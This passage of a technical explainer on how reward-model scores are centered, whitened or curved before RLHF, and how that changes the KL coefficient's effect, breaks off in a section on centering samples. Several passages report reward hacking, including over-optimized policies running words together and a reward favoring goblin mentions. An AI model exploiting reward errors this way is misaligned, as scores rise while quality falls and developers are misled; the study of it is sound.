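# Rescaling reward-model scores before reinforcement learning: whitening, centering and log-sigmoid transforms

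## What does a reward-model score mean, and which parts of it are arbitrary?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can compare two and pick the better one. Developers first train a reward model on these judgements. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score higher.

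A reward-model score has no natural zero, and its unit varies from one reward model to the next. Yet the reinforcement learning algorithm weighs the score against a penalty whose unit is fixed. So before training, practitioners often subtract a value from the score, divide it by a value, or pass it through a curve. The effect of each adjustment depends on where the score came from.

### From comparisons to scores

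Developers start with a language model fine-tuned on good example responses, called the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. For each prompt, they sample two responses, and an annotator picks the better one. To build the reward model, they typically copy the SFT model and add a small linear layer that outputs one number. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used this method to reproduce an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, training on 92,858 comparisons. They read the score at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which marks the end of the response. Their reward models also output numbers at all the earlier tokens, almost always negative, but these are meaningless because the training loss applies only at the last token.

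The rule that connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the step to the form that reward models use. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, divide through by the numerator, and the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ becomes

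$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0)=0.5$.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, the largest reward model scored two models' summaries of a post by someone who lives with a girlfriend but has fallen for a friend. The first summary got 2.87 and the second 1.35. The gap is 1.52, and $\sigma(1.52)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model in effect predicts that 82% of annotators would choose the first.

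Training consists of making such predictions fit the recorded choices. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\bigr).$$

The loss on that pair is 0.20 if the annotator chose the summary that scored 2.87, and 1.72 if the annotator chose the other one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually reverses their order.

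All this assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If A scores one unit above B and B scores one unit above C, then A must score two units above C. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), some set of scores reproduces the log-odds of every comparison if and only if those log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Practitioners fit the model whether or not this condition holds. When it fails, the fitted scores are a compromise that can even reverse the order that careful deliberation would give.

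### The zero point

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Add any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to the reward and it cancels:

$$\bigl(r(x,y_1)+C(x)\bigr)-\bigl(r(x,y_2)+C(x)\bigr)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Adding 100 to every score on prompts about cooking and subtracting 40 from every score on prompts in French would leave every predicted preference probability unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they describe this ambiguity as a well-known weakness of this family of statistical models.

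A trained network outputs a definite number, so it has a definite $C(x)$, but the comparisons did not determine it. $C(x)$ comes from the random starting values of the linear layer and from whatever the network happened to learn about prompts while learning to separate responses. So if a response to one prompt scores 3 and a response to another scores 1, we can't tell from the scores which response is better.

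Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves one additive constant per prompt undetermined. If they also compared responses to different prompts, and enough of these comparisons linked the prompts together, only a single constant for the whole dataset would remain undetermined. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for collecting cross-prompt comparisons and find no inherent advantage in staying within a prompt.

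### The unit

Multiplying the scores, however, changes the predictions. A gap of 1 corresponds to a preference of about 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. If annotators split 73 to 27 on some kind of pair, the loss on those pairs is lowest at a gap of 1, and doubling all the scores increases it. So in principle the scores have a definite unit, with each additional point multiplying the odds of preference by $e$, about 2.7.

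In practice that unit depends on several things that have little to do with response quality, such as training length. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and it never reaches zero. Sun and colleagues point out that a response in a typical preference dataset appears in just one comparison, so one response in each pair wins 100% of the time in the data, however divided the population would have been. A network large enough to memorize its data could therefore keep lowering the training loss indefinitely by widening the gaps. The gaps stay finite because the network has to treat similar pairs alike and because training stops. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, and a second pass would tend to produce larger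 scores.

Noise in the labels, by contrast, shrinks the gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each annotator perceives the true value of a response plus a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that distribution has scale $b$, the preference probability is $\sigma\bigl((r_1-r_2)/b\bigr)$, so comparisons can determine only the ratio of the gap to $b$. If annotators are twice as noisy, the fitted gaps are half as large, even when the true values are the same. Random labelling errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. If a fault in data collection flips one label in ten, a gap that should be 1 is fitted as 0.78, a gap of 3 as about 1.8, and no fitted gap can exceed 2.2.

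*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* adds that, without extra assumptions, comparisons alone cannot distinguish between the reward, how closely annotators attend, and their default habits. A small score gap may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that annotators barely looked. Bradley-Terry scores can represent a habit such as favoring concise answers, and that habit flips the ranking wherever it outweighs the differences that annotators attended to.

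The loss can also change the unit. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the sigmoid that was larger when the annotator preferred the chosen response more strongly, which trains the model to produce wider gaps on clear-cut pairs. With such a margin, a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing returns.

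### How much the scores vary in practice

Huang and colleagues trained reward models at three sizes, with four random seeds each, on the same data and with the same learning rate. Their statistics on the validation comparisons show how much the scores vary when the task stays the same. The ± values are standard deviations across the four seeds.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Average minimum and maximum | Accuracy |
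|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | −5.5 and 8.3 | 62.8% |
| 2.8B parameters | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | −5.0 and 6.0 | 66.9% |
| 6.9B parameters | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | −3.0 and 11.8 | 68.9% |

The loss does not fix the mean score, so the mean can vary between training runs. At 2.8B parameters, it shifts by about 2.4 from seed to seed, which is more than the 1.4 by which scores typically vary within one model. A threshold such as "accept anything above 2" that was chosen on one run would therefore be useless on the next.

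The standard deviation is far steadier across seeds, varying by about 15% at 2.8B and about 5% at the other two sizes. This is consistent with the data determining the unit, at least for a fixed recipe. The standard deviation does change with model size, but not in a consistent direction. The 2.8B model is more accurate than the 1B model and has a smaller standard deviation, while the 6.9B model's is 40% larger than the 2.8B model's. These figures measure the unit imperfectly because they pool responses to many prompts and so include any variation in $C(x)$.

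Huang and colleagues also checked whether score gaps match the probabilities the sigmoid implies, by plotting the gap on each validation pair against how often the model agreed with the annotators. Accuracy rises with the gap, but the curve departs from the sigmoid, and they describe the models as under-calibrated. They suspect the cause is the validation set, which contains 241 different pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, compared with 47 in training. The 1B model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch of annotations to 77% on another, so the 73% accuracy that the sigmoid implies for a one-point gap is at best an average over batches that differ widely.

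### What reinforcement learning does with the score

The language model under training is called the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and the standard objective rewards high scores while charging for distance from that starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

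The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\bigl(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$ over responses that the policy generates, and it is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

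The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of score each unit of divergence subtracts. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.05, so a divergence of 20 cancels one point of score. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward doesn't change the best policy, because it shifts the expected reward by the same amount for every policy. Changing the unit of the score can change the best policy, because larger gaps between scores weaken the penalty just as a smaller $\beta$ would.

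PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm in that study, works token by token. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty can also be divided among the tokens. Each token receives $-\beta$ times its own log-ratio, and the final token also receives the reward-model score. In one completion from Huang and colleagues, the last token receives a score of 4.50 and the others receive only penalty terms.

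The score arrives only at the end of the response, so PPO trains another network, the value model, to help assign credit to individual tokens. At each token, the value model predicts the total reward still to come. A token's advantage is roughly the reward that actually followed minus that prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, and it limits how much a single round of updates can change any probability. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average, and it usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. Lambert notes that many recent setups for training models to reason have turned the penalty off.

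Subtracting a prediction that doesn't depend on the token chosen reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. In PPO, an arbitrary offset in the scores therefore drops out once the value model has learned it. Until then, every response to a prompt with a large positive offset tends to score above the value model's prediction, which makes the updates noisier. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalized rewards to a mean of zero to lower the variance.

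The zero point can also matter when code outside the reward model assigns a fixed score. Huang and colleagues describe giving −1 to any response that never produces an end marker, because the reward model's output is undefined there. Whether −1 is a punishment depends on where the zero lies. If the average score is 4.8, it is a severe one. But for the Reddit post above, the reward model gave 2.87 to the best summary and −3.42 to the SFT model's, so a summary that never ended would have scored higher than the SFT model's complete one.

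### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model only approximates the quality it is meant to measure, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. This is called reward hacking, and it makes the score rise while quality stays flat or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also gets higher scores on new prompts, but those scores don't reflect better quality.

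This happened in two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues, where KL divergence climbed to around 50 and 85. At $\beta=0.05$ the resulting penalties are 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the runs still achieved a higher total reward than the others. The optimization had therefore succeeded, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy ran words together, with openings like "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

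The reward model was weak from the start. On the same preference pairs, the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% for the 2.8B models and 77% for the 6.9B models. Some of the low win rate may therefore reflect an existing disagreement between the reward model and GPT-3.5, though it would be hard to explain the missing spaces that way.

Rescaling cannot correct a reward model that ranks responses in the wrong order. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a production case in which a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other responses to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Any transform that preserves order would still have scored those responses higher, but it could have changed the size of their advantage and therefore how strongly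 training pushed the policy toward them against the KL penalty.

### The ways of changing a score

The simplest adjustments are affine, meaning that they subtract one number from the score and divide by another. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's original project in shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero, which only requires changing the bias of the final layer. Other versions also divide by a standard deviation, and compute the statistics either once from a dataset or repeatedly from the batches that the policy generates. Subtracting the same constant for every prompt sets the average score to a known value but doesn't change the differences in $C(x)$ between prompts.

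Developers can instead set the zero point while training the reward model, for example by adding a loss term that penalizes scores far from zero. The offset doesn't affect the comparisons, so such a term can set it with little effect on accuracy, and the scores come out roughly centered without later correction.

Nonlinear transforms typically make a further gain count for less once a response already scores well. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the log-sigmoid and point out a complication that affine transforms avoid. The curve is steep in some places and flat in others, and the arbitrary $C(x)$ determines where on it a prompt's responses fall. As a result, two reward models that make identical predictions can train different policies. To cancel $C(x)$, they subtract the score of a reference response to the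 same prompt before applying the curve. The developer must then choose what counts as a good enough answer.

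## How does rescaling a reward change the effect of the KL coefficient?

The training objective has an exact solution, and it shows what each kind of rescaling does. Let $r(x,y)$ be the raw score and $u(x,y)$ the reward that training actually uses, after any transform. The policy that maximizes the expected $u$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

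In words, take each response's probability under the SFT model, multiply it by $e^{u/\beta}$, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $u=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives, for any policy $\pi$,

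$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a belief update in which the SFT model is the prior, $e^{u/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Reinforcement learning then looks for the trainable policy closest to that posterior. On this view, choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, and either can go wrong by itself. Rescaling the reward can change the target, or change only how well the optimizer approximates it.

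For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

The scores of the two Reddit summaries differ by 1.52. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of producing the higher-scoring summary rather than the other by $e^{1.52}$, or about 4.6, which is also the Bradley-Terry odds that an annotator prefers it. At $\beta=0.05$, the factor is $e^{1.52/0.05}=e^{30.4}$, or about 16 trillion.

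Real training runs stop well short of such a target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) measured the shortfall on a task with a known reward, the log-odds that a classifier assigned to a text being positive. It estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After PPO had trained on two million continuations, the model's reward was still significantly below the best possible at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. So the formula is more useful for comparing two settings than for predicting where a particular run will end up.

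### Shifts cancel and scales do not

Adding an offset $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator of the formula and $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, and the factor cancels.

Division is another matter. If $u=(r-m)/s$, then

$$e^{u/\beta}=e^{-m/(s\beta)}\,e^{r/(s\beta)}.$$

The first factor cancels, and the second is what the raw reward would give with a KL coefficient of $s\beta$. Dividing the scores by $s$ is therefore the same as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies.

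The table below shows the size of the effect for the reward models that Huang and colleagues trained. The third column gives the effective KL coefficient, in raw-score units, when a developer whitens the scores and sets $\beta=0.05$. The fourth gives the $\beta$ that whitened scores would need to reproduce a raw-reward run at $\beta=0.05$.

| Reward model | Standard deviation of scores | Effective coefficient at β = 0.05 after whitening | β after whitening that matches 0.05 on raw scores |
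|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 0.096 | 0.026 |

A developer who whitens all three and keeps $\beta$ fixed penalizes drift 40% more heavily, per point of raw score, with the 6.9B model than with the 2.8B model. This is an improvement if the larger model's scores are more spread out because of something irrelevant, such as training length, but it discards useful information if they are more spread out because the model separates good summaries from bad ones more confidently.

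The same arithmetic helps in comparing KL coefficients across projects. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model, and used $\beta=0.03$ for summaries of Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 on scores that they had shifted but not scaled. For the 1B model, that corresponds to 0.030 on whitened scores, which matches Ziegler and colleagues' value. The match is rough because the standard deviations in the table come from comparisons that include summaries by many systems.

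*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how over-representing rewarded outputs in the training samples can rescale the reward without the developer noticing. If rewarded outputs are over-represented by a constant factor $\alpha$, the reward term is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the KL term is not, so the KL penalty has $1/\alpha$ of its intended strength. In an experiment with $\alpha>1$, the distorted objective kept rising throughout training, but the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. With $\alpha<1$, the intended objective didn't fall, but it levelled off at a much lower reward.

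If $s$ differs between prompts, so does the effective coefficient. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the starting model is right with probability $p$. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 on a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 99% of the time. Dividing the reward by it gives effective coefficients of $0.5\beta$ and about $0.1\beta$. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the resulting KL divergence between the optimal policy and the starting model. For large $\beta$ it is about $1/(2\beta^2)$ whatever the value of $p$, compared with $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ for the undivided reward. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore move the policy about as much as prompts of medium difficulty, whereas with the undivided reward they would barely move it.

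### Where a shift still matters

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can affect training. The basic policy-gradient update multiplies each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. These gradients average to zero in expectation over the policy's own samples, but they don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, and the added constant multiplies the remainder.

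For the 6.9B reward model, the average squared score is about 26.5 without a baseline and about 3.7 after subtracting the mean. If the size of the update direction is unrelated to the score, uncentered scores require roughly seven times as many samples for the same precision.

Rafailov and colleagues identify $\beta\log Z(x)$, which they call the soft value function of the reference policy, as a natural amount to subtract from the reward. By the identity above, subtracting it leaves exactly $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ as the objective. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all responses, so people usually use a learned value model instead. Earlier work subtracted the score of a human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a single-sample estimate of the same term.

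The zero point of the scores determines how inaccurate the value model is at first. An earlier reproduction by Huang and colleagues documents that OpenAI's 2019 code starts the value model's output layer with all weights at zero, so it predicts a reward of 0 at every token. If the scores average 4.8, nearly every advantage in the first batch is positive. PPO implementations commonly subtract the batch average from the advantages, but this removes only part of the offset. With a common setting of PPO's advantage estimator, the first token of a 53-token summary receives about 7% of a final score that the value model didn't predict, while the last token receives all of it. The offset therefore still gives late tokens higher advantages than early ones until the value model learns to predict it.

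In their later summarization study, Huang and colleagues instead initialize the value model as a copy of the reward model, so it starts with negative predictions at almost every token before the last. Shifting the scores by changing the final layer's bias before copying also shifts these predictions. If the training code shifts the scores afterwards, the predictions stay the same, so the value model's initial error changes.

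A shift does change the target when there are fixed penalties, such as −1 for an unfinished response, because it moves only the finished responses' scores. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty on normalized scores, where −1 is one standard deviation below the starting model's average. In Huang and colleagues' statistics for raw scores, −1 is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean for the 2.8B reward model and 3.0 below it for the 6.9B model. Developers who rescale the scores should rescale such constants with them.

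### Curved transforms have a coefficient at each score

Now let $u=f(r)$ for a smooth increasing function $f$. Wang and colleagues use the ratio formula to see what a transform does to two competing responses. If their scores are close together, near some value $r$, then $f(r_1)-f(r_2)\approx f'(r)\,(r_1-r_2)$, and the exponent becomes

$$\frac{f(r_1)-f(r_2)}{\beta}\approx\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta/f'(r)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(r)=\frac{\beta}{f'(r)}.$$

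Applying a transform $f$ to the reward changes the effective KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/f'(r)$ for responses with scores near $r$. Whitening divides scores by their standard deviation $s$, so its slope is $1/s$ everywhere and the effective coefficient is $s\beta$. For responses whose scores are further apart, the average slope of $f$ between the scores replaces $f'(r)$.

Suppose a transform leaves scores up to 3 unchanged and counts each further point as a quarter of a point. With $\beta=0.05$, the effective KL coefficient is 0.05 between two responses that score below 3 and 0.2 between two that score above 3. Between a response at 2 and a response at 4, the average slope is 0.625, so the effective coefficient is 0.08. No single $\beta$ applied to the raw scores would reproduce this pattern. Any transform that flattens as scores rise, such as the log-sigmoid, has a higher effective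 coefficient at higher scores.

The rule also quantifies the problem that the reward's arbitrary zero point causes for curved transforms. Adding an offset $C(x)$ to the reward changes the coefficient from $\beta/f'(r)$ to $\beta/f'(r+C(x))$.

### How far the optimal policy can move

The SFT model is itself one of the policies that the optimizer could choose, and its KL penalty is zero. The optimum must do at least as well, so

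$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}[u].$$

An expected reward cannot exceed the maximum reward. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})\;\le\;\frac{\max u-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}[u]}{\beta}.$$

The slack in the first inequality is known exactly. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves that any policy's objective is below the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, obtains the same quantity for the policy that generated the training data. For the SFT model, this gap is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The gain in expected reward from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ to $\pi^*$, divided by $\beta$, therefore equals the sum of the KL divergences between them in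 both directions.

Suppose a transform confines the reward to values between 0 and 1 and the SFT model averages 0.5. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy's divergence can't exceed 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The same limit applies to any policy that beats the SFT model on the full objective. The over-optimized 1B runs in the previous section, with divergences of around 50 and 85, would therefore have done worse on this objective than their starting point. With raw scores, the policy can keep drifting as long as it finds responses whose scores outweigh the penalty.

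The bound depends on how far the SFT model's average reward is below the maximum. If a reward has a ceiling of 0 but no floor, and the SFT model averages −6 on some prompt, the bound at $\beta=0.05$ is 120 nats, which barely restricts the policy. Dividing $u$ by $s$ tightens the bound only as much as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$ would.

A ceiling gives some protection that a small KL divergence does not. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty fails to contain reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A policy can move a small share $\varepsilon$ of its probability onto responses with enormous mistaken scores, which can raise the average reward a great deal while the divergence stays small. If $u$ has a ceiling, that move can raise the average by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the ceiling and the average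 value of $u$ for the responses it replaces. The policy can still hack the reward below the ceiling, and a divergence of 10 nats is more than enough for that.

### Rescaling before or after the penalty

All of this assumes that the code rescales the score first and subtracts the KL penalty afterwards. Suppose a response scores 4, its log-ratio against the SFT model is 20, and $\beta=0.05$, so the penalty is 1. Halving the score first gives $2-1$, and the penalty now cancels half of the score instead of a quarter. Halving the total gives $2-0.5$, and the proportion stays at a quarter. In general,

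$$\frac{r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})}{s}=\frac{r}{s}-\frac{\beta}{s}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}},$$

which has the same optimal policy as the original reward. Dividing the sum changes the size of the updates but not the balance between reward and drift.

OpenAI's 2019 code rescales the reward both before and after subtracting the KL penalty. According to the earlier reproduction by Huang and colleagues, it normalizes the reward model's output before policy training begins, subtracts the penalty from each token's reward, and then divides the resulting rewards by their standard deviation in each minibatch. Only the first rescaling changes the effect of a given $\beta$. When the penalty is added directly to the loss, as it usually is in GRPO, dividing the reward at any point has the same effect as dividing it before subtracting the penalty.

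### Adjusting β to hold the divergence fixed

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let $\beta$ vary:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

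Some tasks started from a pretrained language model rather than an SFT model, but the method is the same. The error $e_t$ is the difference between the KL divergence and its target, as a fraction of the target, clipped to 20% in either direction. Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, raising it to pull the policy back if it has drifted too far and lowering it if the policy has stayed too close. The target was 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 when training for positive sentiment.

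This controller largely cancels the effect of an affine rescaling. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,e^{r/b}$, where $b=\beta$ with raw scores and $b=s\beta$ with whitened scores. The divergence shrinks steadily as $b$ grows, so a given target determines $b$, and hence the policy. The controller reaches that policy by settling on $\beta=b$ with raw scores and $\beta=b/s$ with whitened scores.

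The adjustment takes at least 32 updates, because $\beta$ has to fall by nearly half to make up for a standard deviation of 1.91 and can change by at most 2% per update. That is a small part of the roughly 1,950 updates in the style experiments, which used two million episodes in batches of 1,024. Until $\beta$ has adjusted, the two runs follow different paths. Fixed penalties like the −1 still need rescaling by hand.

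The adaptive KL controller adjusts only the KL coefficient, so it can't undo a scale that varies between prompts or a nonlinear transform. With a fixed KL target, these transforms change how the policy's divergence is divided among prompts, and between improving bad responses and improving good ones.

Fewer developers now rely on a controller. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that developers who still use the penalty have gone back to a small fixed $\beta$. Many setups for reasoning models omit the penalty, as do some recent recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. With a fixed $\beta$, a change in the reward's unit goes uncorrected unless the developer adjusts for it. If there is no penalty, the reward has no KL term to be balanced against, so rescaling it by a constant affects only the speed and stability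 of training.

### Comparing transforms fairly

Suppose a developer trains one policy on raw scores and another on transformed scores, both at $\beta=0.05$, and the second shows less reward hacking. The transform may have directed training toward better responses, but it may also have raised the effective KL coefficient and so kept the second policy closer to the reference policy. Because using the same $\beta$ can't separate these explanations, the comparison should match the runs on the KL divergence they reach.

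A simple case shows why divergence is the better measure. If the SFT model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy raises the average score by $s^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, which is 4 standard deviations at 8 nats, whatever the unit of the scores. Korbak and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reward in real training also grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence over the course of a run, though they say their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain it.

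Because a single run gives only one final divergence, researchers usually vary $\beta$ or the KL target and compare whole curves. Rafailov and colleagues did this for several training methods in 22 runs, with PPO targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Every 100 steps they recorded the true reward, which was known in that task, and the divergence summed over all tokens of a response. Wang and colleagues trained policies at several KL coefficients for both raw and transformed rewards.

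Two runs that reach the same KL divergence aren't necessarily equivalent, since they can get there by different routes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules that should lead to the same optimal policies. One periodically resets the reference model to the current policy. The other keeps the original reference model and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. Lowering the coefficient worked notably better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as resetting the reference model. A nonlinear transform may therefore have an advantage at equal divergence, and testing for one requires raw-reward runs at several values of $\beta$. If one of these runs matches the transformed run in both divergence and quality, the transform achieved no more than a larger KL coefficient would have.

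## How are scores centered and whitened with fixed dataset statistics?

A developer can give scores a known zero and unit by measuring the reward model once, before policy training starts, and then applying the same shift and division to every later score. OpenAI's 2019 project worked this way. The earlier reproduction by Huang and colleagues documents how its code does it:

1. Draw prompts from the target dataset and generate responses to them. OpenAI used the fixed pretrained model that the policy starts from.
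2. Score the responses, and compute the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the scores.
3. Compute a gain $g=1/s$ and a bias $b=-m/s$, which give the scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Replace every later score $r$ with $gr+b$.

The 6.9B reward model's scores have a mean of 4.78 and a standard deviation of 1.91, so the gain is 0.52 and the bias is −2.50. A raw score of 8 therefore becomes 1.69.

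A developer can also build the two constants into the reward model. Its final layer computes $r=w\cdot h+c$, where $h$ is the vector the network produces at the last token. Replacing $w$ with $gw$ and $c$ with $gc+b$ makes the model output whitened scores directly. To only center the scores, the developer keeps $w$ and replaces $c$ with $c-m$.

OpenAI's code runs the procedure before and after training the reward model, but only the second run affects the policy. Each time, the code first resets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0 so that it measures the raw output.

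Measuring the mean and standard deviation doesn't take much data. With 1,000 independent responses and a standard deviation of 1.91, the standard error of the mean is about 0.06 points. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard deviation and the effective KL coefficient are both accurate to about 2%. Several responses to one prompt share that prompt's offset, so 1,000 prompts with one response each give a more precise estimate of the mean than 100 prompts with ten.

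Terminology varies, and in *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use "reward normalization" for rescaling with frozen statistics and "reward whitening" for rescaling with the statistics of each training batch. They reused PPO's value model after training to guide a search over possible continuations. The search adds value predictions to rewards, so both must be in the same unit. With frozen statistics, a raw score can be converted into the value model's unit if the two constants were kept. Batch whitening rescales by a different factor in every batch, and that factor is unknown after training, so Liu and colleagues turned it off when they trained their own policies for sentiment and toxicity.

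### Which responses define zero

After centering, a score of zero means "as good as the average response in the sample", so its meaning depends on the sample. OpenAI's early projects used different samples.

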